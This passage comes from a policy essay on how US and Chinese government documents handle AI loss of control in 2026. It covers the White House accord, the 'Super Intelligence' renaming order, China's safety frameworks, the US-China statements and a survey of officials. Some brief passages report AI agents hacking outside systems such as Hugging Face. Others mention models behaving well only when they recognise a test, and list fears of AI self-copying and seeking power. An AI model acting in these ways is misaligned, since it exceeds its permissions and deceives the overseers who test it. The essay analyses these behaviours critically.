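The directive on autonomous weapons attracted the most interest. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, suggested that a new version might radically change the American approach to AI in war. But Horowitz wrote in June that officials had already expected to update the directive, that an update made sense given the pace of change, and that everything depended on its substance. The phrase to look for in a new version is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which has been in the directive since 2012. Trump did not repeat it in his instruction,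 and asked instead for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A weapon could do that by following a lawful order, with no human judgment after the order was given.

The policy on national security systems is the natural place for a new list of forbidden uses, including any nuclear rule. Trump asked for the policy to match the rules for the government's civilian AI as closely as appropriate.

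The stated purpose of the risk strategy is the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of important AI systems. Those are the three traditional goals of computer security, so officials could fulfil the order by writing only about hackers, even though the strategy sounds the most relevant to loss of control. The testing methods may matter more. If they include ways of catching a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test, as Apollo Research has proposed for the Pentagon, they would address a weakness that goes back to the weapons trials of 2012. Trump allowed for classified methods and for publication only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn whether the methods include such checks.

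### The accord of 29 September

By the end of September, the pressure on the White House came mostly from accidents inside AI companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the background as the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. On 29 September, Trump gathered industry leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

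The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing". Based on the summary in Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), these seem to be internal controls, internal audits, outside audits and board oversight. "Controls" here has its accounting sense of a company's checking procedures. This sense is not one of the five meanings of control, though good procedures could help with several of them.

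The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution, and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, signed but told reporters it was only "a start". The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force.

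The outside layers of oversight matter most, as events that day showed. While OpenAI's chief executive was presenting new products, The New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. An internal control does little if executives can overrule it. An outside auditor is harder to ignore, but only if the auditor can publish or go to a regulator. In September 2026, no federal regulator had the power to stop an AI company from training or releasing a model.

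The accord has the same weakness as the voluntary review in June's executive order. Careful companies will comply, but a careless one can stop when a rival gets ahead, which is when the checks are most needed. Still, it was the first time Trump had put his name to a safety agreement aimed at the developers' own conduct.

### Executive Order 14434: AI becomes "Super Intelligence"

The accord called AI "super intelligence", a name Trump made official the same day. He had tried out the name a week earlier at the UN General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to the first, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

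The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They don't have to rewrite old regulations and contracts. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, identifies the document as Executive Order 14434.

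The legal definition stayed the same. In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy lawyers, Dickey explains that "Super Intelligence" covers whatever federal law already defines as AI. The statute describes a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A spam filter fits that description, so it now officially counts as Super Intelligence. The definition also depends on people setting the objectives, an assumption that fails when a very capable system is misaligned.

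Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact, along with any changes to existing laws that mention AI. The deadline was 28 November. On 6 December, the Newsweek article *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still used the borrowed definition to explain the term. Even if the proposal arrived on time, it would change no law until Congress passed it, which looks unlikely. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that from next year Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general, only for a frontier model close to real superintelligence.

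#### Confusion in the agencies

Officials have mostly obeyed. In October the State Department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). When a telecommunications failure grounded flights across the country on 13 November, a reporter asked the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be involved. "We call it 'SI' around here," he answered, then said he couldn't rule anything out. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, thought Mullin was almost joking.

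Both "Super Intelligence" and "AI" remain in official use. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, its programme to secure the AI supply chain, introduced the programme as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. Half of the twelve projects in an Energy Department announcement on "Super Intelligence for science" had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Trump has called people who keep using that term "the enemy".

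#### What happens to the older word

Before Trump signed the order, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the term "superintelligence" already had a meaning. AI researchers use it for a mind far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, and most of them think it doesn't exist yet. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts described the new official usage as more aspirational than accurate.

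The executive branch's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", differs from "superintelligence", the older term for AI far more capable than people, only by a space and two capital letters, and the two sound the same in speech. Alexandr Wang, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt and Hendrycks and is now Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Congress to ban superintelligence. In the executive branch's terms, Wang's warning would apply even to spam filters, and Sanders would be asking for a ban on all AI. No one is likely to misread these two statements, but an official who wants to warn a minister or a general about the older idea has lost the usual word for it and has to describe it at length, which makes the warning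 easier to cut.

The name also changes the emphasis, in Entman's sense. The order praises the "limitless opportunities" of systems that "amplify human ingenuity", so it applies a word for machines that outthink people to tools that help them. A reader who sees "Super Intelligence" every day on the websites of the tax office and the weather service may conclude that superintelligence has arrived and is harmless.

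The new name could also have the opposite effect. "Artificial intelligence" has become a dull phrase, and "super intelligence" makes people more likely to wonder who is in charge of it. Trump said on 4 December that it "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". The remark is vaguer than anything in NSPM-11, but it is about the technology being too powerful, and he named no enemy.

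The order replaces only "artificial intelligence" and "AI", so officials can still use "AGI" and may come to rely on it. The Pentagon's steering committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 on when AGI might arrive, and the report will presumably have to call existing chatbots "Super Intelligence".

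## 2017 to 2026: Chinese documents and joint US-China statements

China's published texts leave little doubt that it wants to win the AI race, but they don't fit as well with the assumption that its government worries little about the technology. That assumption underlies a response to the more than 1,300 AI workers who had called by August 2026 for the United States to slow down AI development. People inside the Trump administration responded by asking "What about China?", because they feared losing a lead that they put at about six months, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A photo caption in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* puts the assumption most bluntly, saying that China and Russia "have no qualms" about replacing humans with AI.

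### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It justified this urgency much as American officials do, arguing that the leading developed countries had made AI a national strategy and that China had to seize the initiative. It also acknowledged that China was well behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

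So each government cites the other's case for speed in making its own, but they aren't necessarily running the same race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of what Beijing wants from them.

In the plan, the State Council also expected AI to disrupt employment, law, ethics, privacy and international norms, and told officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It called for "safe, reliable and controllable" development, and versions of that phrase have appeared in Chinese policy ever since. The plan did not describe machines escaping human control, which the Obama White House had discussed in 2016.

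### Three things "controllable" can mean

The Chinese word *kěkòng*, "controllable", can refer to AI safety or to freedom from foreign dependence, and English readers of a translation can easily assume the first. In 2014 Chinese banking regulators told banks to buy "secure and controllable" technology, and American companies protested because they reasonably understood this as an instruction to stop buying from them. In Chinese industrial policy the usual phrase is *zìzhǔ kěkòng*, "independent and controllable".

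Xi Jinping used both senses of "controllable" in an April 2025 speech to the Politburo. He wanted an "independent and controllable" base of AI hardware and software, which is about chips and sanctions. He also wanted systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable", which is about the technology going wrong. The first sense corresponds to supplier control and is close to what French officials mean by *maîtriser*. China's foreign ministry still talks about AI in terms of independence. When American agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of copying American models, the spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to "self-reliance", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

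The third sense is control by the state. Since August 2023, binding Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". An official who enforces those rules would not consider a chatbot controllable if it freely discussed the 1989 Tiananmen protests, even if it obeyed its user. This sense matches none of the five meanings of control, though it resembles operator control with the Communist Party as the operator.

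The word *ānquán* adds to the difficulty because it means both "safety" and "security". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute when it shifted the institute's focus, but a Chinese institute could make the same shift without changing its name.

The word for losing control, *shīkòng*, is clearer but still somewhat ambiguous. The 2025 edition of China's main AI safety framework uses it for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to terrorists, which is a misuse risk.

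### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. One of the initiative's principles is that AI should always remain under human control. The initiative is a diplomatic text of a few pages and imposes no obligations.

A year later, National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) and described it as a way to implement Xi's initiative. Most of the framework is about ordinary problems such as biased data, leaks, fraud and flawed code. But the ethics section includes an entry on AI becoming uncontrollable in the future, in which the committee warned that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from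 people.

This is loss of control in the strict sense, and it is more explicit than anything in NSM-25, which Biden signed six weeks later. It reaches the third level of the four-level scale. Self-awareness is a distraction, because a system could do everything else on the list without it.

The remedies are limited by comparison. The committee called for effective emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors but set no deadline. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the framework as applying mainly to the private sector. The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. It also does not cover the armed forces, the part of the Chinese state that Americans worry about most.

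The committee, TC260, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The national computer emergency response centre led the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, according to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). The drafters refined the categories of risk and explored how to grade them. The new version gives detailed technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

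In 2024, loss of control was one entry near the end of a list of risks. In 2025, preventing it became part of a new governing principle, together with trustworthy use. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap". China Daily (2025) reported a commentary on the regulator's website in which Wang wrote that the aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that the stakes included humanity's long-term survival. In its announcement, the regulator used the older vocabulary and promised a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" environment for AI, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

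### The white paper and the laws

The more authoritative documents discuss AI less. In May 2025, the State Council's information office published *China's National Security in the New Era*, a white paper that is the nearest Chinese equivalent to an American national security strategy. It is based on Xi's "holistic" idea of national security, which covers some twenty fields, from food to outer space. AI is one of the newer fields and gets only brief treatment. Political security comes first, above all the security of the Party's rule. On Entman's questions, the white paper presents instability as the main danger and blames it largely on foreign forces that want to contain China.

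An official who works from this white paper will probably understand "AI security" primarily as protection from foreign pressure and domestic unrest. This is also a tool framing, though a different kind from the Pentagon's.

Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and added the law's first article on AI. Under the article, the state is to improve ethical rules, strengthen the monitoring and assessment of risks, and supervise AI security. The article is legally binding but contains almost no detail, and the more detailed 2025 framework is not binding. Until a regulator issues rules that are both detailed and binding, no Chinese company has a specific legal duty to keep its models from escaping control.

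### Do the passages guide policy?

Specialists disagree, partly because they are looking at different kinds of evidence.

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the think tank CNAS, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that China was unusually likely to cause an AI disaster. They cited its record of industrial accidents and its officials' habit of hiding bad news. Their article predates both versions of the framework, but a framework doesn't end that habit, because a provincial official who is afraid to report a chemical leak will also be afraid to report a problem with an AI model.

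Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, argued the other side in TIME in August 2025. He noted that China's national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, and that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. The emergency plan is good evidence. By comparison, when British ministers were asked in 2026 whether their public risk register would include loss of control, they avoided the question. The product removals are weaker evidence because that campaign mostly targeted deepfakes, unregistered services and illegal content.

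Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment are somewhere in between. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), they read version 2.0 as a guide to how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk, and as a roadmap for later standards. They see growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. What advisers think is easier to establish than what the leadership will fund, but it still matters because Chinese regulators often make this committee's standards a condition of product approval.

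China may also have adopted the new language to gain a say in global rules, whether or not it shares the fears of the people who write them. One commentator in China Daily said that with version 2.0 China was "further aligning with international norms".

The best evidence of the framework's influence on policy is how regulators act when safety conflicts with other goals. Zhipu made its cyberattack model free to download in 2026, although the framework had already raised concerns about open-source abuse. If the framework strongly guided policy, it should have prevented that kind of release. American regulators couldn't have stopped an equivalent release either, so this is evidence against the idea that China is more careful than the United States, but not evidence that it is more reckless.

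### A definition that almost no weapon meets

Chinese diplomats have had a position on autonomous weapons since 2018, when they told UN talks in Geneva that they would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal ones. They gave such weapons five characteristics:

- they are lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the process
- nobody can terminate them once they start
- they kill regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets
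- they can learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expect

The third and fifth items come close to describing loss of control, and the fifth goes beyond anything in the Pentagon's 2012 directive. But the ban would cover only weapons that meet the whole description, and no rational commander would order one. It would not cover a drone that picks its own targets but has a working off switch, or the development of any weapon, since the proposal applied only to use.

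The definition is therefore compatible with a great deal of military automation. Almost every weapon already counts as "under human control" by this standard, which is one reason to be careful with that phrase in a Chinese statement.

### Lima, November 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House's written account, both affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and the NSCAI had asked for such a pledge in 2021.

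The understanding concerns operator control at the highest level and is meant to prevent unintended escalation. It applies to AI that nobody controls only in that a launch order would have to go through a person.

The Lima statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's own framework, published the month before, extended to the information that reaches the president. A leader who launched because software wrongly reported incoming missiles would still meet the Lima wording, because a human made the decision.

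### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

A similar but smaller incident happened during the American war with Iran. CNN reported it on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The Intercept's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), published ten days later, comments on CNN's reporting, so the facts come from CNN and its anonymous sources.

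An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which circulated within the military. American forces were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when a closer review found the mistake. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, summarises CNN's report of the incident.

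*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that CNN did not report what the ship was actually carrying or where it was going. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

Biddle goes further and writes that the episode could have led to human extinction, which seems too strong. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American warships shadowed it for weeks until an inspection in a Saudi port found nothing. China was furious, but there was no war. However, diplomats talked throughout the *Yinhe* affair, while this episode was apparently decided in minutes or hours, in the middle of a war, with armed men about to land on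 the deck.

Biddle is also right that the error happened "under direct human supervision". The analyst chose to use the chatbot, officers chose to act, and other officials chose to stop. The failure was overreliance, not an AI escaping human control, and the danger was unintended escalation.

A rule against this may have been in force, because Biden's framework forbade agencies to issue intelligence reports based only on AI without warning the reader, and Trump did not rescind it until June. Whether the analyst broke the rule depends on how much of the report relied on AI and what readers were told about it.

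Neither government appears to have cited the incident in public. US Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment. Six days after CNN's story, China's defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, was asked about military relations with the United States. He spoke about communication, cooperation and managing differences, and did not mention the ship, according to the transcript in 中国军网's *2026年9月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026). Xi was on a state visit to the United States that day, which may explain the restraint. State media discussed the incident more openly, but the analysts in Feng's article were academics and industry figures, not officials. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, argued that the two countries could build ways to stop technical failures from becoming crises without sharing algorithms or military models.

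### The September 2026 dialogue and incident channel

After Xi's visit, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions", September 2026). The channel's most obvious use is to prevent unintended escalation, but it could be just as valuable in responding to a loss of control over an AI system.

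If an AI agent under test in California broke into the network of a Chinese hospital, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, Chinese officials would take it for an American cyberattack. With a channel, American officials could call to explain that the agent was acting on its own, and perhaps share what they knew about stopping it.

But a real attacker would tell the same story, so the call would help only if the Americans could back it up, for instance by sharing the agent's logs, which might reveal how a company's best model works. Missile hotlines are easier in this respect because both sides know what a missile is and who can launch one.

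### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. Trump, China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent each gave an account of what the two leaders agreed about AI. Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026) includes Trump's remarks and China's account. Bessent gave his account to CNBC on 20 November, after returning from China. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports it, and *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) has the fullest version of Bessent's words.

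| Account | What it contains | Meaning of control |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Some "joint guardrails" are needed, with no details | Unclear |
| Bessent | Humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"; no autonomy "for major military actions" | Operator control, to prevent unintended escalation |
| China | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | Broad enough for operator control or loss of control |

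Only Bessent described an agreement about military decisions, and no written statement released after the talks records it, according to Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026). He may have reported accurately what the two men said, but a spoken understanding that one side's finance minister describes on television is weaker than the Lima one, which the White House wrote down. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

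China's sentence nearly repeats the principle in Xi's 2023 initiative, so China made no new concession by including it. China's sentence is also the only one of the three that could cover an AI system escaping from a civilian laboratory.

Bessent's version also has problems. He didn't define "major", and a navy might not consider shooting down one drone a major action, though the escalation the NSCAI feared would begin that way. Requiring humans to be "involved" is also weaker than requiring them to decide. By "SI" Bessent means all AI, but the natural Chinese translation is the term for superintelligence, and a promise about superintelligence would not restrict any weapon either country has. Translators would have had to settle this if there had been a written text.

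Trump could make Bessent's version binding on the US military by putting it in the new edition of Directive 3000.09. The directive's existing standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", may not commit American forces to the same thing.

The ship incident shows a weakness in the Shenzhen formula. Humans were involved at every stage of the decision and no AI was acting autonomously, so the boarding party would have fully complied with the formula.

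## Why the documents stress competition, and what follows from it

Most American strategies since 2017 present AI mainly as a way to beat a rival. There are at least six plausible explanations, and which ones are right matters to anyone who wants governments to take loss of control more seriously. Better evidence should lead officials to include loss of control if they left it out because the evidence was thin. But if they left it out because Congress had asked them how to win, better evidence will change little until somebody asks them a different question.

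### Six explanations

Each explanation can be checked against the order in which the documents appeared.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it is true | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The writers' instructions asked how to win | Bodies that study a rival omit loss of control, and bodies that study the technology include it | Fits the NSCAI, the USCC and the British science papers, but not MI5's warning of 2025 |
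| The writers came from defence and technology firms | The more insiders, the more talk of competition | Mixed: the USCC went further than the NSCAI with fewer insiders |
| Large groups had to agree on the text | Groups avoid the subject and single authors are franker | Poor: 28 countries accepted the Bletchley wording, while Hegseth signed his strategy alone |
| Evidence of loss of control was thin | Mentions become more frequent and concrete as AI improves | Fits Britain and China, but not the United States |
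| Civilian agencies had the job | The same government's civilian documents cover it | Fits Britain until late 2025, but not the American plan of 2025 |
| The discussion is classified | Leaks and private remarks show more worry than public texts | Little evidence either way |

Official instructions explain the stress on competition better for the commissions than for presidential strategies. Congress told the NSCAI to advance AI and the USCC to watch China, and each did so. But presidents write their own instructions. When Trump asked his advisers in January 2025 for a plan to achieve dominance, his request explains why they wrote one but not why he wanted it.

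The argument that industry promoted the emphasis on competition has more detailed support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a forthcoming academic paper, describes the NSCAI as "stacked with industry insiders". It also recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every policy the company wanted.

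This shows that companies cited the race when asking for things. It is weaker evidence that they caused the government's view, since French and Canadian officials also left loss of control out of their strategies and had other reasons for hurrying. People from industry have also warned of the danger, including Schmidt and Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* and the AI workers who called for a slowdown in the summer of 2026.

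The most charitable explanation is that there was little evidence of danger. This fits Britain, where the warnings became more concrete as the models improved, but the American warnings faded. The Obama White House described machines beyond human control in 2016, when there was almost no evidence for them. Biden's 2023 order covered models that evade human control. By December 2025, with far more capable models in use, the National Security Strategy mentioned no danger from AI. A change of president explains this better than a change in the evidence, although Biden's own memorandum had already retreated from his order.

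Outsiders can't properly test whether classification explains the public emphasis on competition. The British technology ministry's AI risk register shows that unpublished documents sometimes do cover loss of control. But the best-known account of what Biden's senior officials said privately shows that, at least in this case, the public texts understated how much officials cared about competition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this account, in which Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with those officials "came back to China".

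### What current and former officials told a survey

Surveys of officials can also show what they believe beyond what the official texts state. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues conducted one for the Institute for Security and Technology, *AI and the Future of National Security*, published on 2 September 2026. It was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI and was one of the three organisations that wrote to the NSCAI in 2020.

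The team invited 350 people through professional networks and other participants' suggestions, and offered $150 for completing the survey. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed it. About 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and nearly half of those had served in the Pentagon. But 55 percent listed technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, and 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

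For the central question, respondents estimated the probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or higher. The middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

The Institute for Security and Technology's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes the scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which is close to the strict definition of loss of control. The survey report usually uses a shorter phrase without that condition, which could also cover an agent that is out of control for only an afternoon. The announcement also presents the median as a share of people, reporting that 33 percent expected the scenario.

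Other answers suggest that many respondents had something milder than the strict version in mind. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Many therefore seem to expect that people will either regain control or survive losing it.

In the most quoted result, 61 percent judged the risk of catastrophe to be at or above the level they would accept in return for the benefits of AI leadership. That is 61 percent of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, so they may not think the risk is too high. The foreword's phrase "a majority of respondents" is too strong.

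#### How far officials differ from their documents

The sample can't show what the average national security official thinks, because people who worry about AI are more likely to agree to spend 40 minutes answering questions about it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overrepresent people interested in these risks. The sample also can't show that any particular author privately disagreed with a text, because the answers are anonymous and the team did not match people to documents. Beliefs in 2026 reveal little about why the NSCAI wrote what it did in 2021.

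The survey can show that the worry is not confined to a few eccentrics. If all 111 respondents answered the question about control, about 97 of them gave a figure of 10 percent or more. Even if all 239 people who didn't complete the survey would have given a lower figure, those 97 are more than a quarter of everyone invited. It is therefore hard to believe that American documents omit loss of control because nobody in the field takes it seriously.

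The respondents' priorities were also closer to the documents than the headlines suggest, because they too put adversaries first. Asked for the top three threats from AI to national security, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries and 51 percent included automated disinformation. The passive kind of loss of control, in which humans gradually hand over decisions to AI, tied for third at 39 percent with weaknesses in AI systems that hackers could exploit.

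The larger gap is about speed. Hegseth wrote in January 2026 that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. The respondents leaned slightly towards caution and would not have prioritized general-purpose, highly autonomous AI. Most supported arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons. Few were confident that an operator could regain control of an AI agent that had exceeded its limits. Forty-eight percent thought it depended entirely on how people had set the system up, and 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible.

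One respondent complained that "AI is framed as a tool to acquire rather than as a strategic environment". Another thought that leaders had worried too much about risk and held back innovation.

The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and its lead author expects that the summer's incidents would have changed the answers. Repeating the survey with the same people would be an easy way to check this.

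### What follows from calling something a security threat

Officials who privately fear loss of control might still hesitate to put it in a security document, because calling something a security issue has consequences. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of these consequences in a 1998 book on what they called securitization. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) summarises their view that an issue becomes a security issue when people with authority successfully present it as a threat to survival that requires extraordinary measures, so security is not an objective condition.

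Securitization begins when someone with standing, such as a president, announces that something people value is in mortal danger. If the audience accepts this, the government can do things that would normally meet resistance, such as keeping secrets, overriding private contracts or skipping the usual procedures. Entman's theory of framing explains why some remedies come to mind more easily than others, while securitization explains how a government gets permission to use them.

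The American documents contain clear examples, such as the priority rating the USCC wanted for AI suppliers and the board Hegseth set up to waive rules.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the related argument that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security turns ordinary policy choices into questions of survival, leaving regulators with almost no acceptable reply. In 2024, for example, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill but gave other reasons, so it is hard to know how much the warning mattered.

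*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that people are easier to persuade of a threat when they have no direct experience to check the claim against. Anyone can try a chatbot and judge how dangerous it seems, but nobody outside a classified AI project can check what its managers say about it or about the rival project that supposedly justifies it. Moving AI development into secret programmes would therefore make later claims of an emergency harder to challenge.

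The theory applies equally to loss of control. Gladstone AI's plan included prison sentences, and the emergency plan from the Ottawa workshop included shutting down the internet. These measures may be justified if the danger is real, which the theory can't establish. But anyone who wants loss of control treated as a national security threat should expect secrecy and emergency powers too, and secrecy would make it harder for outside researchers to check whether the safeguards work.

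### Does talk of a race make a race more likely?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of race language from the risks of an actual race, such as the temptation to cut corners. They worried that the language could do harm even if no race was under way. A government that wrongly believes it is behind in a race will spend more and test less. Its rival will see this and do the same, and after a few years the two will be in a real race.

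In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the story of an American race with China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He thought the real race to AGI was mostly between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his view that people linked to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence, and adds that China might feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

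The evidence that China has different priorities is fairly good. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy, known as AI Plus, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore" paths to general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool computing power, as a state programme to build AGI would need to do. The evidence that American rhetoric changes Chinese behaviour is much weaker. The best example is an anecdote from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

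One objection is that rivals would compete whatever the documents said. China announced its goal of leading the world in AI in July 2017, five months before Trump's first National Security Strategy. Companies race for profits, and if the real race is between American laboratories, gentler language in Washington won't slow them down. Some specialists take competition as given and look for ways to manage it. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts argued that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. One alternative they proposed was an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

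No one has cleanly tested the effect of softer language. Biden avoided naming China in NSM-25, but his administration had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and a Chinese official would reasonably have paid more attention to those restrictions than to the memorandum's wording.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that could justify an American race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be dangerous. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, because a country about to lose everything has reason to act first. They argue that it also raises the risk of losing control of the system and of undermining liberal democracy at home. Their argument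 does not depend on the effect of competitive language.

This is a good argument against the USCC's proposal, which assumed that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage. It is weaker against the 2025 Action Plan, because a country can lose market share without fearing for its survival.

Race language probably affects AI development less than chips, money and the companies' own rivalry do. It matters most inside a government, where it determines whether an official can suggest waiting without sounding disloyal. That is a good enough reason to use less of it, but a government still has to acknowledge its rival, because voters who pay for chip factories are entitled to know why.

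### Counting what the strategies contain

Several researchers have tried to replace this kind of argument with systematic coding, sorting passages into categories or measuring which words appear together. Their work is useful but less conclusive than one might hope.

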